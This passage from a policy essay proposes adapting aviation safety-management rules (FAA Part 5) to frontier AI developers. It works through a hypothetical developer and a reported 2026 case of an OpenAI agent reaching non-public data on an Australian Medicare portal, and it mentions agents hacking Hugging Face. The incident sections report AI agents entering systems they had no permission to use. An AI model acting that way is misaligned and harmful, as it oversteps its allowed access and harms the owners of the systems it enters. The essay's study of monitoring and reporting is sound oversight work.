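| Founder and chief executive | Yes, if nobody can force a release | Yes, within the budget | Yes | Only as far as the cloud contract allows |
| Chief safety officer | No, she advises | Her department only | Her department only | No |
| Chair of the foundation | No, the foundation can only stop releases | No | No | No |
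| Head of the cloud company | Only over its own sales of the models | Its own money | Its own staff | Yes |

Only the founder passes the first three tests, so he would qualify if he also accepted ultimate responsibility.

Part 5 has no test for equipment, but an AI version should have one for computing power. After its agents broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI began searching its records for similar incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search uses about 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. If Wexcombe's chief safety officer had $60 million a year, a similar search would use up her budget within 120 days, and she would still need someone to reassign the processors from other work. The founder could order that, provided the cloud contract let him move computing power from training to safety.

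If Wexcombe found a dangerous fault, the founder might also be unable to make the cloud company switch the model off for its own customers. Part 5 deals with a similar arrangement by covering both the company that designs an aircraft and the one that builds it under licence. An AI law could likewise require the cloud company to have its own accountable executive for the models it sells.

The drawback of choosing the founder is that he may gain more than anyone else from an early release. Section 5.25 would only stop him from claiming later that someone else was in charge. It would not make him more cautious, so he would still need people who could challenge him. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "risk owner" for each risk, board-level oversight of senior managers, and an independent audit function. All three could work alongside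 an accountable executive. The foundation's appointees on the board can already check the founder, and a law could require them to, though Part 5 places no such duty on airline directors.

### Managers whom the regulator accepts

A rule like Part 119 would require Wexcombe to appoint qualified heads of certain functions, likely model training, safety testing, security and incident response. The regulator would check their qualifications before Wexcombe began operating under the law, and Wexcombe would have to report later changes and vacancies within 10 days.

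The 10-day notice would be useful and take little effort. If Wexcombe's head of security left during preparations for a release, the regulator could ask who was doing her job.

Requiring a minimum number of years of experience, as Part 119 does for a director of operations, would work badly for frontier AI. If an AI law demanded three years of running safety tests on frontier models, few people outside the existing developers would qualify, so new companies would have to hire from their rivals. Some of that experience would also be with methods the field had abandoned. AI also has no equivalent of a pilot's licence.

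Lawmakers could instead copy the director of safety role, for which Part 119 requires no licence or minimum years of experience. They could also borrow the Swiss procedure, in which the company explains why its candidate is suitable and the regulator may interview the candidate. Either would give officials more discretion, which they could use well only if some of them knew the work.

Unlike the FAA, an AI regulator would have no past revocations to check in a manager's record, so it would need a wider test of character, like Australia's fit-and-proper test for airlines. It could then reject someone who had hidden an incident from officials.

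Inspectors and auditors might also move between the regulator and the companies they check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. The FAA's comparable two-year rule applies only to inspectors who leave to represent an airline. A rule for both directions would suit AI better, because inspectors, auditors and developers' staff are likely to come from the same small group of specialists. But it would make recruiting harder for a new regulator.

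### The risk management loop

Like an airline, Wexcombe would have to assess the risks of its systems and procedures whenever they changed or its monitoring revealed a problem. The state laws concentrate on catastrophes, but this requirement would also cover smaller failures, such as an agent opening files it had no permission to read.

Campos and colleagues describe how a developer could run such a loop. It first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. One of their examples is a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses a measure of danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test, and a measure of how well its safeguards work. When the model reaches a set level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they cannot, development stops until they can.

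A hypothetical example shows how the levels depend on one another. Suppose Wexcombe expects 20 criminal groups a year to attempt such an attack with its model, each with a 5 per cent chance of success if there were no safeguards. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent. If the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, it falls to about 9.5 per cent, just inside the limit. If the next model doubled each group's chance of success, the safeguards would have to stop 19 attempts in 20 to keep the risk the same.

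The result depends heavily on how many groups try, which nobody knows. If 40 groups tried instead of 20, the original model with the original safeguards would have an 18 per cent chance of enabling an attack, almost twice the limit. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to estimate such figures, but the experts have few past cases to go on. Larkfield Air, the invented airline, also had to guess how many late touchdowns would end in an overrun, but it could have asked other airlines about theirs.

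The loop can still be useful if the first estimate is wrong, because the company has to check afterwards whether its controls work. AI developers have an advantage here because they can observe rare faults more often. An event that happens once in 10 million landings would occur at Larkfield's Port Ellery runway about once in 2,800 years, whereas an agent fault that happens once in 10 million test runs would appear about 100 times in a billion runs. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents.

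A developer with complete records could therefore measure how often its agents broke the rules, change a safeguard and measure again. It could not measure the chance of a rare catastrophe this way, and a good everyday record may not mean that the chance is low. The loop would still require Wexcombe to write down its assumptions about catastrophic risks, so that an inspector could question them.

Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratic processes. They cite the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures of less than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. But that limit applies to aircraft design, while Part 5, which covers how companies are run, lets each company set its own tolerance. The official number exists where engineers can test parts and calculate how often they fail, which AI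 developers cannot yet do for most of their risks. Under the framework, developers would publish their own limit until regulators set one, and would justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

### Confidential reports from staff

Wexcombe would need a channel for employees to report hazards and suggest improvements without fear of reprisal. California and Illinois already require anonymous channels for reports of catastrophic dangers. Part 5's channel is broader, so an engineer who thought a test environment was badly isolated could report it without having to show that the danger was catastrophic.

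If Wexcombe also had to send its regulator a summary of these reports every six months, as some aircraft manufacturers must, officials could see which hazards staff kept raising and ask what managers had done about them. Six months is a long interval for AI, however, because a report made in August might not reach the regulator until February, and Wexcombe might have replaced the model by then.

Keeping safety reports secret is a bigger concern for AI than for aviation. A report describing a weakness in Wexcombe's security would be valuable to a thief, and a collection of such reports from every developer would be even more valuable. The regulator could ask Wexcombe only for the number and type of reports and its response to them, and inspect the details on its premises. Congress protected the aviation summaries from public disclosure requests, and an AI law could do the same.

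A rule against reprisals also cannot remove every reason to stay silent. An engineer who owns shares in Wexcombe could lose money if her report delays a release, even if her manager welcomes it. Wexcombe should therefore not depend on staff reports alone. OpenAI found the Australian incident by going back through its records, a check that, like a flight recorder, does not depend on someone choosing to report.

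### Warning others about a hazard

A duty to notify others of hazards would require an AI developer to warn a supplier about faulty software, or to tell a website's owner, who may have no other way of knowing, that an agent had found a way into private files. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October 2026 that the Australian government might not have discovered the access if OpenAI had not reported it.

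To limit the risk of a leaked warning helping criminals, a developer could send details only to those able to fix the fault, as the air ambulance company did in the FAA's example. If hundreds of warnings might overwhelm the people receiving them, the developer could rank the warnings by urgency. Neither risk would justify delaying a warning for weeks, since the fault will stay unfixed until its owner hears of it.

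### Who would have had to act in the Australian case?

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed public and non-public data on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. The company said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

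Part 5 does not apply to OpenAI. The table below compares the events with the duties that similar rules would have imposed. It is based on Information Age's account of documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Duty under rules like Part 5 | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 19 June | OpenAI prepared to run the agent | Assess the risk of the new system | The manager allowed to accept that level of risk |
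| 19 June | The agent accessed the portal | Monitor operations | Safety managers |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | Investigate it, reassess the controls and warn those able to address the hazard | Safety managers, with the accountable executive directing corrections |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | None with this date | — |
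| 11 September | Services Australia saw the email | Investigate the warning, if the rules covered the agency | Services Australia |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the fault and took the portal offline | Control the risk, if the rules covered the agency | Services Australia |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident | None | — |

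Before the test, the first duty would have required someone at OpenAI to consider what might go wrong if an agent without the usual safeguards could reach outside websites, and a manager with the right authority to accept the risk. This might have prevented the incident, but the manager could also have judged it unlikely and gone ahead with the test.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the incident. Part 5 requires monitoring but does not set a time limit for detecting a problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it while reviewing training incidents, after learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A safety management system requires a similar review after an incident, in which the company must look for new hazards and failed controls.

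OpenAI then waited another four weeks before notifying Services Australia. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to inform people "even with partial information". He also said that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

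An accountable executive should make these decisions. Once the security team had recorded the incident, the managers running the safety system would have had to report it to the executive, who could have ordered a warning without waiting for the full investigation. But Part 5 requires "regular" reports, so the executive might have heard about it late. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in September, about a week before the formal notice. If Altman had been the accountable executive, investigators could have asked what his managers had told him by then. The published accounts do not show whether he knew.

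A literal copy of Part 5 might not have required the warning. Section 5.57 of the FAA's rule covers only "interfacing persons", who contribute to the safety of the company's own products or services. The airport qualified because Larkfield relied on its lights to land safely. Services Australia ran a website that an agent visited, and it did not contribute to the safety of OpenAI's models. Section 5.57 also sets no deadline, so even if the agency had counted as an interfacing person, OpenAI could have argued that an email on 10 September was soon enough.

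An AI law would therefore have to require developers to notify, within a fixed time, the regulator and anyone whose systems an agent had entered. If OpenAI had been given 72 hours from 12 August, the period New York allows for critical incidents, it would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If Services Australia had then responded as quickly as it did in September, the portal would have been offline by about 21 August instead of 15 September.

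The 72-hour reporting duty in New York's own law would probably not have covered this case, because nobody was hurt. Aviation's faster reporting requirement for accidents is also outside Part 5.

OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice it. An emergency response plan like the one in Part 5 could have helped, because it must cover coordination with other organisations. A developer that had agreed contacts with governments in advance would have known whom to call. The government added to the delay, as the email took another eight days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute after the agency had seen it. One official reporting office would have avoided much of this.

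Kwon said that OpenAI has since started monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and that it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI could therefore give notice that quickly once it had the monitoring in place.

### What Australia proposes to do

In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered. One asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations do not themselves create a duty or set a start date. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans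 to introduce legislation in 2027 and set up a regulator that can evaluate models and impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

The review also recommended considering criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Such penalties could discourage the reports the government wants, because a developer that searches its records may find evidence against itself. HeadTopics reports that companies are likely to get some protection if they report in time. Aviation regulators offer similar protection to airlines that disclose their own violations. Southwest's misuse of that protection suggests that Australia should withdraw it from a developer that keeps reporting the same fault without fixing it.

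### Approving an implementation plan

An AI law could also borrow two documents that aircraft manufacturers need, an organisational description and an FAA-approved implementation plan. Wexcombe's description would cover its research teams, test environments, computing power and the cloud company's role. Its plan would list the procedures for meeting each duty.

This would force a useful argument about scope at the start. Wexcombe might prefer to apply the system only to models it sells. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because even a model that a developer never deploys outside the company can cause harm. The Australian incident supports their argument.

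An approved implementation plan can stay useful even though AI changes quickly, because it mainly describes who decides, who checks and how staff report problems, and these change more slowly than models do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend matching checks to the speed of change, with periodic deep reviews of governance, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of the fastest-changing parts.

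The plan should also set out when it stops being valid. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, uses the aviation rules for software tools as a model. When a tool or its operating environment changes, the company has to show that the tool's approval still holds or qualify the tool again. Zietsman wants the documents that govern AI systems to carry similar conditions. Under such a rule, Wexcombe would have to revise its plan before it first gave agents internet access, because the old approval would not cover that change.

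A company can have complete documentation and still be badly run, as the FAA found at Boeing. Zietsman's paper also promotes a quality framework for AI documents, so its claim that 37 per cent of them fall below a quality threshold needs an independent check. The idea that approval should lapse after major changes does not depend on that figure.

The FAA gave manufacturers three years to put their safety management systems into operation. That would be too long for AI, because Wexcombe might replace its models several times in that period. A shorter deadline seems reasonable for a large developer that already publishes a risk framework, although a small one would need more help.

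### What AI lacks

Aviation regulators have long accident records, agreed technical standards, experienced staff and a certificate they can withdraw. An AI regulator would begin with little of this, and the hazards of AI are less well understood.

The difference in technical standards is the hardest to overcome. Zietsman explains that for the most critical aviation software, engineers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. EASA's research describes the link between requirements and the finished system as "statistical rather than deterministic". A regulator could not currently approve a frontier model the way the FAA approves an aircraft design, but it could still check how the company manages risk. This is one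 reason to borrow from Part 5 before borrowing from type certification.

Safety management systems exist to find hazards before accidents happen, which partly answers the point about accident records. An airline assesses a new route before any crash there, and a developer can assess a new agent before it has broken into any computer system. But Part 5 covers conditions that could "foreseeably" cause an accident, and airlines have a century of experience to draw on. The engine maker in the alternator case had six warranty claims to examine. A developer may have no comparable evidence about a capability that has just appeared.

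Campos and colleagues therefore add a search for unknown risks, in which people inside and outside the company test a model without a fixed list of dangers. Their example is models that can read very long documents. Developers had worried about models learning dangerous biological knowledge in training, but these models could also get it from a document supplied by a user. AI developers should include this kind of testing in their risk management, even though Part 5 has no direct equivalent.

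Part 5 already requires a new assessment when a system changes, so it allows for products that change. But when changes are frequent, assessments can pile up. Boeing's assessment of parts removal was still unfinished after seven months, and an AI developer could release a new model in that time. An AI law should bar developers from making a major change until they have finished assessing it, which Part 5 does not clearly do.

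A regulator's inexperience would be difficult to fix quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose outside auditors so that governments don't have to supply all the expertise. They define four levels of assurance, depending on how much an auditor relies on the company's word. The lowest matches the best current practice. The two highest are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level. For now, an AI regulator would have to accept some claims it could not fully verify, and should say which ones.

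Frontier AI developers do not hold a certificate that a regulator could revoke, but a regulator could still restrict what they do without licensing the whole company. The FAA rarely needs to close a company to influence it. Its limit on 737 production probably put more pressure on Boeing than the $3.1 million fine did. An AI regulator could have the power to stop one activity, such as testing agents with internet access, until the developer had fixed its controls. It would need legal authority and a way to check whether the developer had complied.

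### Does the order of adoption matter?

Aviation regulators added safety management systems on top of detailed rules that an airline's own risk decisions cannot override. Wexcombe would have far fewer fixed rules alongside its system. If Wexcombe judged that unmonitored agents on the internet were an acceptable risk, its regulator might have no grounds to overrule it except flaws in its paperwork.

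This is a strong reason not to adopt the aviation system alone, but lawmakers need not wait for a full set of technical rules. They do not yet know what many of those rules should be, and reports from developers would help them find out. They could start with a few firm duties that do not depend on settled science, such as monitoring agents during tests, reporting unauthorised access within a fixed time, and keeping records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. The risk management loop would cover the rest, and regulators could turn its common findings into rules.

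Regulators could also start with voluntary schemes, as the FAA did in 2007. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power. They address most of their recommendations to industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which they argue can use AI companies' expertise to deal with new risks. Aviation partly supports this, because airlines learned a great deal by pooling their safety data. But those airlines were already certified and inspected. When the FAA relied on volunteers outside the large airlines, few charter and commuter operators joined, and Boeing took years to start the safety management system it had promised.

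Voluntary schemes would therefore suit sharing information between developers and working out good methods, but the law should require developers to report incidents. In the Australian case, OpenAI used its own judgement about when to report, and it has since said that a legal framework would give it "clear expectations".

Australia may be the first country to try a version of this order. According to HeadTopics, its national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, are meant to set out how companies should report incidents, and the legislation and the regulator would follow. If the standards set a short reporting deadline before the government settles the penalties, the government could learn how many incidents developers find, and what kinds, before it writes the more detailed rules.
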